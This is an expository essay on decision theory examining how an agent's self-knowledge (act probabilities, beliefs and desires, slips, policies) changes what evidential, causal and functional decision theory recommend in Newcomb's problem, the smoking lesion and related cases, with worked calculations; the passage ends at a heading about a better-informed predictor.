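# What an agent knows about its own decision procedure in Newcomb-like problems

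## The cases, the theories and the kinds of self-knowledge

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Its rival schools agree about most everyday choices but disagree about Newcomb-like problems, in which an act is evidence about some state of the world that the act does not cause. Usually, either somebody has predicted the act or something inside the agent produces both the act and the state. Either way, the strength of the evidence depends on what the agent already knows about itself, which descriptions of these problems seldom mention.

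The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

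Suppose two agents face these boxes and both follow evidential decision theory (EDT), which says to choose the act with the best expected outcome when the act itself is treated as evidence. One is certain that she will take both boxes, and the other is unsure what she will do. The money and the predictor are the same for both, but the unsure agent takes one box and the certain agent takes two. The certain agent gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so she cannot work out what it would be evidence for and cannot compare it with two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with making the general point in 1977 that an agent who follows EDT can end up doing anything, whatever else she knows, if her beliefs about her own act are extreme enough.

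So a fact about an agent's view of itself can reverse a theory's verdict. The remaining questions are which of these facts matter for which theories, and whether a case that leaves them out has an answer.

### The three rules

EDT has two main rivals. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that says to choose the act whose causal effects have the best expected value. Functional decision theory (FDT), which is much newer, is the rule that says to choose as if fixing the output of one's decision function wherever that function is computed or predicted. All three rules have the agent list the possible states of the world, weight the value of each outcome by a probability, and add up. They differ only in the probability. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, set the sums side by side, with *a* for an act, *s* for a state and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the value of the outcome:

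- EDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × u(a, s)
- CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)
- FDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(fdt(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

The term P(s | a) in the EDT sum is a conditional probability, equal to P(s and a) divided by P(a). It is the share of the agent's probability for doing *a* in which *s* also holds. It is undefined when P(a) is zero, as P(one-boxing) was for the agent who was certain of two-boxing.

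The "do" in the CDT sum is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. A graph, G, represents the agent's beliefs, with arrows from causes to effects. Intervening on the act means setting its value directly, recomputing the probabilities of everything downstream of it, and leaving all other probabilities unchanged. The calculation therefore ignores any evidence the act would have given about its own causes.

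FDT uses the same operation at a different point in the graph. The agent sets fdt(P, G), the output of its decision function given its probabilities and its graph, and whatever computes or predicts that output changes too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. It makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048 while the other's answer stays the same. The graph therefore needs arrows for logical dependence as well as for causes, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no general method yet for drawing the logical ones.

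For Newcomb's problem the sums are short. Under EDT, counting a dollar as a unit of value, they are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends one box, by a wide margin. With these payoffs, it recommends one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, can describe Newcomb problems that involve no fantastic powers of prediction.

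Under CDT, the agent assigns some probability *p* to box B being full, and its choice does not change *p*. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*. An agent following CDT can reach this verdict without knowing what it is likely to do.

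FDT gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but for a different reason. In FDT, setting the output of the decision function changes the prediction as well as the act.

### Common causes and screening off

The smoking lesion, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is the case usually contrasted with Newcomb's problem. An agent is deciding whether to smoke. In its world, smoking does not cause lung cancer but is correlated with it, because an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot observe or control whether it has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to it, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking, since neither the act nor the output of the decision function affects whether the agent gets cancer.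 EDT, on the usual reading, recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence that the agent has the lesion and so is likely to get cancer.

A third case, predictor blackmail, begins with a rumour that termites are doing $1,000,000 of damage to the agent's house. A reliable predictor then sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor had resolved to send it only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay.

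The smoking lesion problem depends on a common cause, an event that produces two others and so makes them go together although neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the example of a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants, where the food has a 10% chance of being tainted. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill if the food is tainted and a 10% chance if it isn't, which gives each a 17% chance overall. The leading lady's illness is evidence of the leading man's, because if she is ill, the chance that he is ill too rises to about 43%.

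If the manager now finds out that the food was tainted, the chance that the leading man is ill is 80%, whether the leading lady is ill or well. The tainted food screens off one illness from the other. In general, a fact screens off an act from a state when the act gives no further evidence about the state once the fact is known. With C for the cause, S for the sign and E for the other effect, the condition is P(E | C and S) = P(E | C).

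The same thing happens to an agent that learns whether it has the lesion. If it has the lesion, EDT values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $10,000. If it does not, the values are $991,000 and $990,000. Either way, EDT recommends smoking by a margin of $1,000, as CDT does.

If the agent has not learned this, its choice under EDT depends on *x*, the probability of the lesion given that it smokes, and *y*, the probability of the lesion given that it refrains. Under EDT, refraining is worth $980,000 × (*x* − *y*) − $1,000 more than smoking, so EDT recommends refraining only if *x* exceeds *y* by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. That threshold is very low, but the standard statement of the case does not give the size of the gap between *x* and *y*. Yudkowsky and Soares reuse their model of Newcomb's problem with the labels changed, as the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William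 Harper had suggested, which amounts to setting *x* at 1 and *y* at 0. For an agent that has already noticed a craving for cigarettes, there might be no gap left. Philosophers call this idea the tickle defence of EDT.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the common cause is whatever in the agent leads to both the prediction and the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* identifies this cause, for a rational agent, with the agent's beliefs and desires. If the agent knows these well enough to screen off its act from the prediction, the chance of a full box is the same on either choice, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* defends a modest version of this result. The encyclopedia notes that EDT and CDT may still disagree if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent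 decides.

Neal rules out this possibility by stipulating that, in a Newcomb problem, nothing the participant knows alters the probability of a correct prediction given the act. That includes a felt inclination to take one box. This condition is incompatible with screening off. Suppose some piece of self-knowledge made the prediction independent of the act, and left the agent with probability *q* that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. The prediction would then be correct with probability *q* given one-boxing and 1 − *q* given two-boxing, and these cannot both be 99%. So a defender of the tickle defence and a reader who accepts Neal's conditions may have different agents in mind, even if they agree about the boxes and the payoffs.

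### Acts and policies

In the cases so far, the agent picks an act. It could instead pick a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation it might make. The difference matters when the agent sees something relevant before it chooses.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing it full. An agent who sees the million and is choosing an act compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking only box B, so it takes both under both EDT and CDT.

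From the standpoint the agent held before it looked, the policy of taking both boxes whatever it sees has an expected value of $11,000. The policy of taking only box B when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that carries out the better policy will leave behind $1,000 that it can see when box B is full. Updateless choice means choosing a policy from the standpoint held before any observation, then carrying it out. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the agent must both evaluate policies instead of acts and stop conditioning on what it has observed. If it picks a policy while still taking the full box as given, it will generally do what it would have done anyway.

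Evaluating policies instead of acts changes what CDT recommends even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the agent has nothing to observe. An intervention on the act comes too late to influence the prediction, but an intervention on the policy can influence it, because the predictor bases her prediction on the policy. A version of CDT that evaluates policies therefore one-boxes. Such a predictor reads the agent's disposition, the standing feature that settles what it would do in a given case. Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT as a choice among acts, but they prefer to formulate it as a choice among policies.

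### What an agent may know about itself

The phrase "the agent knows itself" can mean several things, and an agent may have some of this knowledge without the rest:

- Its coming act. An agent can be sure what it will do, from habit or from its past record, and know nothing of the causes.
- Its beliefs and desires. These go into the choice, but an agent can know them and still be unsure how it turns them into an act.
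- The theory it follows. Two agents with identical beliefs and desires will act differently in Newcomb's problem if one follows EDT and the other CDT.
- Which theory is correct. This is a fact about rationality, and an agent may follow CDT faithfully while suspecting that EDT is right.
- Its program. The full instructions settle what the agent does on every input, including shortcuts and errors that the name of a theory leaves out.
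- Its program's output. The output follows from the program and its input by logic alone, yet an agent can have the program in front of it and not have worked out the result.

The literature already separates several kinds of self-knowledge. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, breaks the defence of EDT into distinct assumptions: that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, that the agent knows this, and that it is aware of those beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich grants that the agent knows its choice comes from its beliefs and desires, but objects that it may not know how they produce the choice, and may not be sure that it chooses by maximising expected utility.

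*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) makes a similar separation mathematically, using one variable, M, for the agent's own model of the world and another, D, for the decision theory it follows. Most earlier definitions of EDT and CDT leave out D, so they cannot represent an agent who is mistaken about which theory it follows. Doubt about which theory is correct is hardly a sign of poor reasoning, since Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes more than fifty years of debate over Newcomb's problem with no consensus in sight.

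An agent can have a program without knowing its output, which is easiest to see when the agent faces a copy of itself. MacDermott and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same source code. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each agent can see that they share the same code and that it will produce the same policy in both of them, but it can find out what that policy does only by deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same gap when they define FDT. Their agent's model of the world contains a variable for the output of its own decision function, which the agent can represent without knowing its value.

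Some of these kinds of knowledge lead to others. In Sjölander's definitions, the agent's theory and its model of the world together determine its act, so an agent that knew both and had worked out what they imply would know its act before performing it. For an EDT agent, knowing the causes of its act might screen off the act from the prediction, but knowing them fully would also reduce the probability of every other act to zero, and the EDT formula is undefined for acts with zero probability.

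## Assigning a probability to one's own choice

The EDT formula divides by P(a), the probability an agent assigns, before choosing, to its performing act a. If this act probability is zero or missing for one of its options, the agent cannot apply the formula to that option.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an agent called Eve, who applies the EDT formula exactly. Their model of Newcomb's problem specifies all her beliefs about the predictor and the boxes, but not her probability *r* of one-boxing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so Eve's probability that she one-boxes and box B is full is 0.99 × *r*. Dividing by *r* gives the probability that box B is full if she one-boxes, which is 0.99 whatever the value of *r*. Eve therefore values one-boxing at $990,000 whether *r* is nine in ten or one in a billion. (The paper prints $999,000, apparently a slip, since it gives $990,000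 for FDT on the same odds.) But if *r* is exactly zero, she can't divide by it, so one-boxing has no defined value for her and she takes both boxes.

Carl, who applies the CDT formula, also has a probability of one-boxing, and it affects how likely he thinks it is that box B is full. That probability is 0.99 × *r* + 0.01 × (1 − *r*), or 0.01 + 0.98 × *r*. The two agents' sums compare as follows:

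| Probability of one-boxing (*r*) | Eve: one box | Eve: two boxes | Carl: one box | Carl: two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | $11,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | $990,000 | undefined | $990,000 | $991,000 |

Carl's expected payoffs rise and fall with *r*, but the expected payoff of two-boxing is always $1,000 higher, because the chance of a full box is the same in both sums and cancels. He can also evaluate an act that he is certain he won't perform, because an intervention sets the act directly, without dividing by its probability. In problems where the better act depends on the state, the chances need not cancel, and CDT's recommendation can change with what the agent expects itself to do.

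Fiona, who applies FDT, expects to one-box and is therefore about 99% sure that box B is full. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this confidence gives her no reason to take both boxes, because it does not carry over when she evaluates two-boxing. To evaluate two-boxing, she supposes that her decision function has a different output, and in her model changing the output also changes the prediction.

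If Eve is certain that she will two-box, she two-boxes, so her belief is true and nothing she observes about herself will correct it. The same problem arises without a predictor. If she is offered a choice between $1 and $100 and is certain that she will take the $1, she takes it. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn with this point about extreme beliefs.

### Can a deliberating agent have act probabilities?

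A defender of EDT might say that an agent who is still deliberating can't be certain what she will do. Some philosophers hold the stronger view that she can't assign any probability to her own act, which is expressed in a phrase associated with Isaac Levi, "deliberation crowds out prediction."

*Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (Spohn 1977), which Yudkowsky and Soares cite, defends this stronger view. Spohn holds as a principle that an adequate decision model contains no probabilities for acts, so he rejects the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT, which treats acts as events with probabilities like any others.

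The ban on assigning probabilities to one's own acts also covers any event that the agent thinks depends on her act, since she could use that event's probability to calculate the probability of her act. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, if *p* is her probability that box B is full, then her probability of one-boxing, *r*, is (*p* − 0.01) / 0.98. An agent who thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty is therefore committed to a 50% probability of one-boxing. Spohn accepts this consequence, so his deliberating agent can assign a probability to the box being full given each act, but not an unconditional probability.

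In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek argues against the view that an agent may not assign probabilities to her own choices while deliberating. He objects that the view would also rule out probabilities for other people's behaviour. If a man believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq for his holiday, then while choosing where to go he may not estimate how likely she is to worry. If he believes his twin will choose as he does, he may have no opinion about what his twin will choose. Hájek also objects that the agent's probabilities would have to disappear when she starts deliberating and come back when she stops, although she learns nothing at either moment that would justify the change.

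The first of Spohn's two arguments for the principle is that act probabilities have no use. A decision maker needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like it, then picks the act she likes best, however probable it was. Her act probabilities therefore can't be inferred from her choices and preferences, and Spohn thinks a decision model should contain only what can be. Hájek replies that Jeffrey's formula does use act probabilities, as do models in which an agent revises them while deliberating. He adds that the primary role of probabilities is to express uncertainty, and an agent who hasn't decided is uncertain what she will do.

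Eve's calculation gives some support to each side. Her formula works only if *r* exists and is above zero, as Hájek's reply requires. But every value between zero and one leads to the same choice, so an observer could not infer *r* from her choice, much as Spohn claims. The appeal to Jeffrey's formula is also awkward for Hájek, who thinks the formula should not use conditional probabilities obtained by division.

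The premises of Spohn's second argument are that a probability must be reflected in the odds at which somebody would bet, and that an agent's readiness to bet on her own act does not depend on the odds. To illustrate the second premise, suppose a diner prefers red wine to white by the equivalent of $5, and somebody offers her a bet that she will order white. If the bet costs $1 and pays $7, she can accept it, order white and gain $6, which more than makes up for drinking white. If it costs $100 and pays $106, she can do the same. The odds are 6 to 1 in the first case and about 1 to 17 in the second, but the bets are equally attractive because she can make sure of winning, so only the net gain matters.

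Levi, who acknowledges a debt to Spohn, also identifies probabilities with fair betting rates in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). He considers an agent who strictly prefers one option to another and sets her betting rates by the probabilities she assigns to her own acts. The only rates she can defend are 1 for the option she prefers and 0 for the other, which rules out intermediate probabilities for those acts.

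Both versions are weak because they identify probabilities with betting rates. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he had bet a million dollars on it, because the bet would keep him awake. A bet on one's own choice similarly gives the agent a new reason to choose one way, so the odds she would accept are a poor guide to what she thought before anybody offered the bet. Rabinowicz had already examined both the betting argument and the argument from uselessness in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), and he also opposed the conclusion.

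Levi has a further argument that does not mention bets. Its premises, as Hájek reconstructs them, are these:

- Principles of rational choice sometimes do real work, by ruling out an option that is available to the agent.
- An agent who assigns probabilities to her acts must be certain that she will choose rationally, and so certain that she won't take an option the principles rule out.
- An option is available to an agent only if her beliefs leave open that she will take it.

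Given the last two premises, the principles rule out only options that are already unavailable, so they don't help the agent choose. Levi concludes that the agent should not have assigned probabilities to its own choice.

Hájek denies that a rational agent must be certain of her own rationality. She could also be certain that she will choose the best option before working out which one it is. His most important objection is to the third premise, because a diner who is certain she will order red can still order white. Carl's case supports this, since he can be certain that he will two-box and still work out what one-boxing is worth, but Eve's does not, because her formula excludes any act that she is certain she won't perform. So Levi's argument is a good objection to combining act probabilities with Eve's formula, but a weaker objection to having act probabilities at all.

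### Ramsey's thesis

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey held a related view. He thought that an agent's present choice is, for that agent, irrelevant to any past event, although other people and the agent's later self can treat it as a sign of the past. For the agent at the moment of choice, it is "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency".

Taken literally, the thesis settles Newcomb's problem, because it makes EDT recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. The predictor has already either filled box B or left it empty, so P(full | one-box) and P(full | two-box) are equal for the agent. An observer who sees the agent take one box could still sensibly bet that box B is full. The thesis likewise makes EDT recommend smoking in the lesion case.

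The claim that an agent's choice tells her nothing about the past is different from Spohn's. She could accept it and still be 70% confident that she will take both boxes. Hájek makes a similar point about the passage from Ramsey. He thinks it implies at most that the past gives the agent no evidence about her choice, and people can have probabilities without evidence.

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) supports Ramsey's idea with the bilking argument. Suppose an agent believes that her act matches some past fact. If she could learn that fact before choosing, she could choose whichever act breaks the match. So a free agent, while deliberating, cannot regard her act as correlated with anything she might learn before she makes up her mind.

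But the agent cannot look inside box B before she chooses, so she cannot break that correlation on purpose, and the bilking argument does not apply to it. Price instead uses a thought experiment to decide which correlations an agent should take seriously. A random device assigns people to one-boxing or two-boxing with equal chances. If the predictor is a seer who foresees even the device's results, the people assigned to one-boxing will on average be much richer, so Price recommends one-boxing. But assigning people at random to smoke or refrain would break the link between smoking and the hidden cause of cancer, so he recommends smoking. Price would go on to call any dependence that survives this test causal, and on that usage EDT and CDT never disagree.

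By Price's test, people facing a more ordinary predictor should take both boxes. Price accepts that any halfway realistic predictor would fail badly at predicting random choices, so its success would not survive the test. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a predictor who builds a model of the agent and reasons about what the agent will do. Such a predictor could be right about 99% of considered choices and no better than chance about coin tosses. People who deliberate and take one box would then nearly always find the million, even though they should take both by Price's test. Whether the test is right here depends on whether an agent should think of her own choice as if it were random. A one-boxer has little reason to grant that she should.

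Price also holds that an agent who is deliberating has no credences about her own act, because her authority over it overrides any prediction. Hájek accepts that she has this authority but concludes that she does have such credences. An agent choosing a wine can notice a slight inclination towards the red before anybody else can, so she has more to base a probability on than an onlooker does. Following a 2002 reply to Levi by the philosopher James Joyce, Hájek suggests that an agent's will generates its own evidence and overrides what her past behaviour would suggest. According to Hájek, Price proposed in a 2015 talk that a deliberating agent may have act probabilities so long as they are "muted" and do not guide the decision, a proposal that gives up the claim that she has none.

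### Being certain and still deciding

Katia Vavova, commenting on Hájek's paper, describes the crowding-out view as a ban on considering predictions of one's own choice while deliberating. An agent could obey this ban and still have probabilities for her own acts, as long as she put them aside. Hieronymi argues in *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026) that she need not put them aside, even if she is certain what she will do.

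Hieronymi's argument starts from two questions, whether I will do something and whether to do it. Evidence bears on the first, and reasons for acting bear on the second. Answering the first does not answer the second, so predicting an act, however confidently, is not deciding on it. Many philosophers conclude that the two questions belong to separate points of view, and that an agent cannot treat her act as certain while she is deciding on it. Hieronymi thinks this confuses being certain with being out of one's control. If someone has a 30% chance of developing a fatal genetic illness and nothing she does will alter that chance, the outcome is uncertain but she has nothing to decide. An outcome can also be certain and still depend on an agent's decision, if she is certain of the decision too.

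An agent can be sure what she will choose before she has decided. The best example uses testimony, since an agent who predicts her choice by going through her own reasons may end up making it. Suppose a close friend is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust the friend's judgement enough to be sure too. You have not decided, because you do not yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. You do not have to forget the prediction as you move towards the decision, and your progress confirms it.

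If Hieronymi is right, a defender of EDT cannot dismiss the certain Eve as impossible, though Hieronymi does not discuss Newcomb's problem. On her view, an agent can be sure of one act, and so give every other act a probability of zero, while the choice is still hers to make. This certainty does no harm in Hieronymi's "happy cases", where the act the agent predicts is also the one she has most reason to do. Eve's choice of $1 over $100 is more like the unhappy cases, such as the professor who knows he will put off a review he ought to write. But the professor can see that writing the review would be better and look for a way around his weakness. Eve cannot see that she is making a mistake, because her formula leaves the value of taking the $100 undefined.

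### Acts with probability zero

The simplest fix is to leave out acts with a probability of zero, as the EDT formula in Yudkowsky and Soares does. Eve then always has a verdict, but the verdict is whatever she was already certain she would do. Jeffrey's theory doesn't solve the problem either. In Spohn's statement of it, the rule that ties an event's value to the values of the ways it could come about applies only to events with a probability above zero, so the value of an act with a probability of zero isn't connected to its likely outcomes.

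No act has a probability of exactly zero if there is always some chance of an accident, or if the agent explores by taking each act at random with a small probability. Every expected value is then defined, but the agent can still choose wrongly, as Yudkowsky and Soares show for accidents with their Cosmic Ray Problem. Eve chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if it does, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her. She then expects to lose $900 by taking it ($100 − $1,000), so she takes the $1 and, as before, her belief turns out to be true.

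EDT can recommend taking the $100 even if Eve thinks she is very unlikely to take it, as long as most of that small probability comes from choosing the act and not from accidents. Suppose Eve gives some weight to being the sort of agent who takes the $100 without any ray. Once that weight is more than about nine times the probability of a ray, the chance that taking the $100 signals a ray falls below 10%, and EDT recommends taking it.

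Hájek's preferred repair is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. For example, the probability of an event given itself should be 1, even if the event has no probability of its own. Spohn opposes Hájek on act probabilities but reaches a similar position. The models he favours give each act its own probabilities for the outcomes, but assign no probability to the act itself. His approach also deals with the cosmic ray, because he counts something as an act only if the model puts it under the agent's complete control. Taking the $100 doesn't meet that condition, since a ray can interfere, but deciding to take it does. A ray is no more likely after one decision than after the other, so the agent should decide to take the $100.

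In Newcomb's problem, this repair allows an Eve who is certain of two-boxing to evaluate one-boxing, but it does not determine what value she should use for P(full | one-box). Her probability of one-boxing is zero, and so is her probability of one-boxing and finding the box full, so any value is consistent with both. She might reason that the predictor is right 99% of the time whatever people do, and use 0.99. One-boxing is then worth $990,000, so she takes one box and her certainty was mistaken. Or she might reason that the predictor has almost certainly recognised her as a two-boxer and would not have foreseen a freak choice of one box. She should then use 0.01, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 against $11,000 for two-boxing, so she takes both. Neal's condition, that nothing the participant knows alters the chance of a correct prediction given the act, would require 0.99. The usual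 description of the case gives only the predictor's record with other people, which is consistent with either value.

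## Knowing one's own beliefs and desires

In both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, the evidence comes from other people, through the predictor's record with earlier players in the first and the statistics on smokers in the second. An agent also knows things about herself that these figures leave out, such as whether she has a craving. According to the tickle defence, EDT no longer recommends refraining from smoking once she takes this knowledge into account.

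To put numbers on the smoking lesion, suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Then 90% of smokers have the lesion, and so do 10% of non-smokers. As before, the chance of cancer is 99% with the lesion and 1% without it, so the probabilities of cancer are:

- Given smoking: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892
- Given refraining: 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108

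If Eve, who applies the EDT formula, knows only these figures, she values smoking at $109,000 and refraining at $892,000. She refrains.

### Noticing an urge

The tickle defence has four steps:

1. The lesion makes people smoke only by giving them an urge to smoke.
2. The agent notices whether she has the urge.
3. Given that she has it, or that she doesn't, smoking is no further evidence about the lesion, and so none about cancer.
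4. EDT therefore sees the same risk of cancer on either choice, and recommends smoking for the $1,000 of pleasure.

The third step does not require the urge to be a perfect sign of the lesion. Suppose that 11 in 12 people with the lesion have the urge, as do 1 in 12 people without it, and that 98% of people with the urge smoke, compared with 2% of people without it. These figures give the same overall smoking rates as before. In a population of 2,400, the numbers are:

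| | Urge | No urge |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with the lesion | 1,078 | 2 |
| Smokers without the lesion | 98 | 22 |
| Non-smokers with the lesion | 22 | 98 |
| Non-smokers without the lesion | 2 | 1,078 |

Among people with the urge, those with the lesion outnumber those with healthy arteries by 11 to 1, both among smokers (1,078 to 98) and among non-smokers (22 to 2). If Eve notices the urge, her probability of cancer is about 0.908 whether or not she smokes. Smoking is now worth $92,667 to her and refraining $91,667, so she smokes. If she notices that she has no urge, her probability of cancer is about 0.092 whether or not she smokes, and smoking is again worth $1,000 more than refraining.

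Some descriptions of the smoking lesion case may already give the agent this knowledge. The online post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* describes a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and that nobody can test for, but a person who knows she enjoys smoking has already carried out a rough test. In the standard version, the lesion makes people love smoking, and the agent knows that smoking is worth $1,000 to her. If that figure measures the love the lesion produces, she already knows about her desire, or "tickle", before she starts to calculate.

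### How exact the self-knowledge must be

Let *s* be the agent's probability of cancer given that she smokes, and *r* her probability of cancer given that she refrains, after she has taken everything she knows about herself into account. EDT recommends smoking if

$1,000 + (1 − *s*) × $1,000,000 > (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000,

which simplifies to *s* − *r* < 0.001. (This is the earlier threshold of about a tenth of a percentage point, now measured in the probability of cancer instead of the probability of the lesion.) Without introspection the gap is 0.784. Introspection that removed 99% of the gap would leave nearly 0.008, and EDT would still recommend refraining.

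Even a slightly unreliable sense of one's own urges can leave a gap of that size. Suppose Eve seems to feel the urge, and such impressions are right 99% of the time, with random errors. Smoking would confirm her impression, while refraining would be a reason to think it mistaken, because people with the urge hardly ever refrain. Her probability of having the urge is above 99.9% given smoking but only about 67% given refraining. The gap in her probability of cancer is then about 0.27, so she refrains. With these figures, EDT would recommend smoking only if her impressions were wrong less than about once in 40,000 times.

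The precision she needs depends on the stakes, since the threshold is the value of smoking divided by the value of avoiding cancer. If smoking were worth $300,000 to her, the threshold would be 0.3, and impressions that were right 99% of the time would be good enough. But at the standard stakes, the tickle defence requires nearly perfect self-knowledge.

### Eells's version

A hidden cause might also influence people without producing any urge they can feel, so the philosopher Ellery Eells looked for a tickle that every rational agent has. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), he set out to show that EDT gives the same prescriptions as CDT, both in the alleged counterexamples and in general. He reasoned that a rational agent performs an act because it comes out best given her beliefs and desires, so a lesion can make her smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that favour smoking.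 Knowing those beliefs and desires then serves the same purpose as noticing an urge, and philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle.

Spelled out, the assumptions that Armendt separates are these:

- The common cause affects the agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires.
- The agent believes this.
- She evaluates her options rationally in the light of those beliefs and desires.
- She knows what her beliefs and desires are, including how strong they are.
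- If she fails to carry out her choice, the failure is not itself evidence about the common cause.

If R fully describes her beliefs and desires, these assumptions are meant to imply that P(cancer | smoke and R) = P(cancer | refrain and R), which is again screening off.

The first assumption is plausible for ordinary causes of smoking, which mostly work by changing what people want. Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) discusses the tickle defence alongside medical examples in a chapter on realistic cases. His version requires only that the agent know enough about her desires and beliefs to learn nothing more about them from her act. At the standard stakes, however, she must still know a great deal about them.

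Armendt doubts that rationality guarantees the first two assumptions. He imagines an agent who believes that, in a random 1% of her decisions, space aliens influence her choice in ways that do not depend wholly on her beliefs and desires. In the other 99% she is fully rational. She cannot tell which decisions the aliens influence, so she never knows that her beliefs and desires alone produced her choice. Armendt thinks it would be absurd to say that decision theory cannot guide her. If whatever interferes with her choices also tends to occur with the lesion, a 1% doubt is probably much larger than the 0.001 threshold allows.

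Eells's original argument also assumed that the effects of a common cause are independent once the cause is known, as in the example of the two actors and the tainted food. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defend EDT without this assumption. They conclude that EDT's presuppositions concern rational deliberation, not the nature of causality. Their defence is more general, but it depends more on the assumptions about how the agent chooses and acts.

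### Slips between choice and act

The assumption about slips is easy to overlook because people nearly always do what they choose to do. Bas van Fraassen showed why it matters with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel, 1986) uses Richard Jeffrey's figures, in which two prisoners get four years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. The prisoners think so much alike that each regards his own choice as a sign of the other's.

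If the prisoners can't slip, meaning fail to carry out their choices, or if their slips are unrelated, a prisoner who knows his own beliefs and desires already has the evidence that his choice would give about the other prisoner. Confessing gets him a shorter sentence whatever the other does, so EDT recommends confessing, as CDT does. Van Fraassen adds that each prisoner might slip, and that whatever makes one slip would probably make the other slip too. Suppose a prisoner has decided to confess and is nearly sure that the other has as well. If he stays silent, it will be because he slipped, and the other has then probably slipped into silence too. He therefore expects about one year in prison if he stays silent and four if he confesses, so EDT recommends silence. Knowing his beliefs and desires doesn't already give him this evidence, because they don't cause the slip.

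Making slips rarer does not help either. EDT evaluates an act by what it would be evidence for, and an extremely improbable act can be excellent evidence, as in the Cosmic Ray Problem.

According to Armendt, the defence needs a condition he calls symmetric fallibility. In the lesion case, a person with the lesion must be exactly as likely to choose refraining and slip into smoking as to choose smoking and slip into refraining, given her beliefs and desires, and the same must hold for a person without it. Armendt reports that Eells and Sober defend a similar condition. They argue that an agent who expects her act to match the state, however she decides, has no reason to consult a decision theory. In milder cases, they say, EDT goes wrong only to the extent that standards of rational choice do not apply. Armendt replies that a choice can still make a great deal of difference when slips are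 more likely in one direction than the other. In his view, unless her act is inevitable, an agent has every reason to deliberate, and EDT can still give her bad advice.

Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's version is realistic. The influences must stop a prisoner from carrying out his decision without changing his mind, as a stroke or a dose of truth drug might, and it is hard to see why either both prisoners or neither would have a stroke. But Sobel thinks the case only has to be possible. That seems a fair reply to Eells, who aimed to show that EDT and CDT agree in general, though it matters less to someone who only wants to defend EDT's advice about smoking.

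### A predictor who knows more

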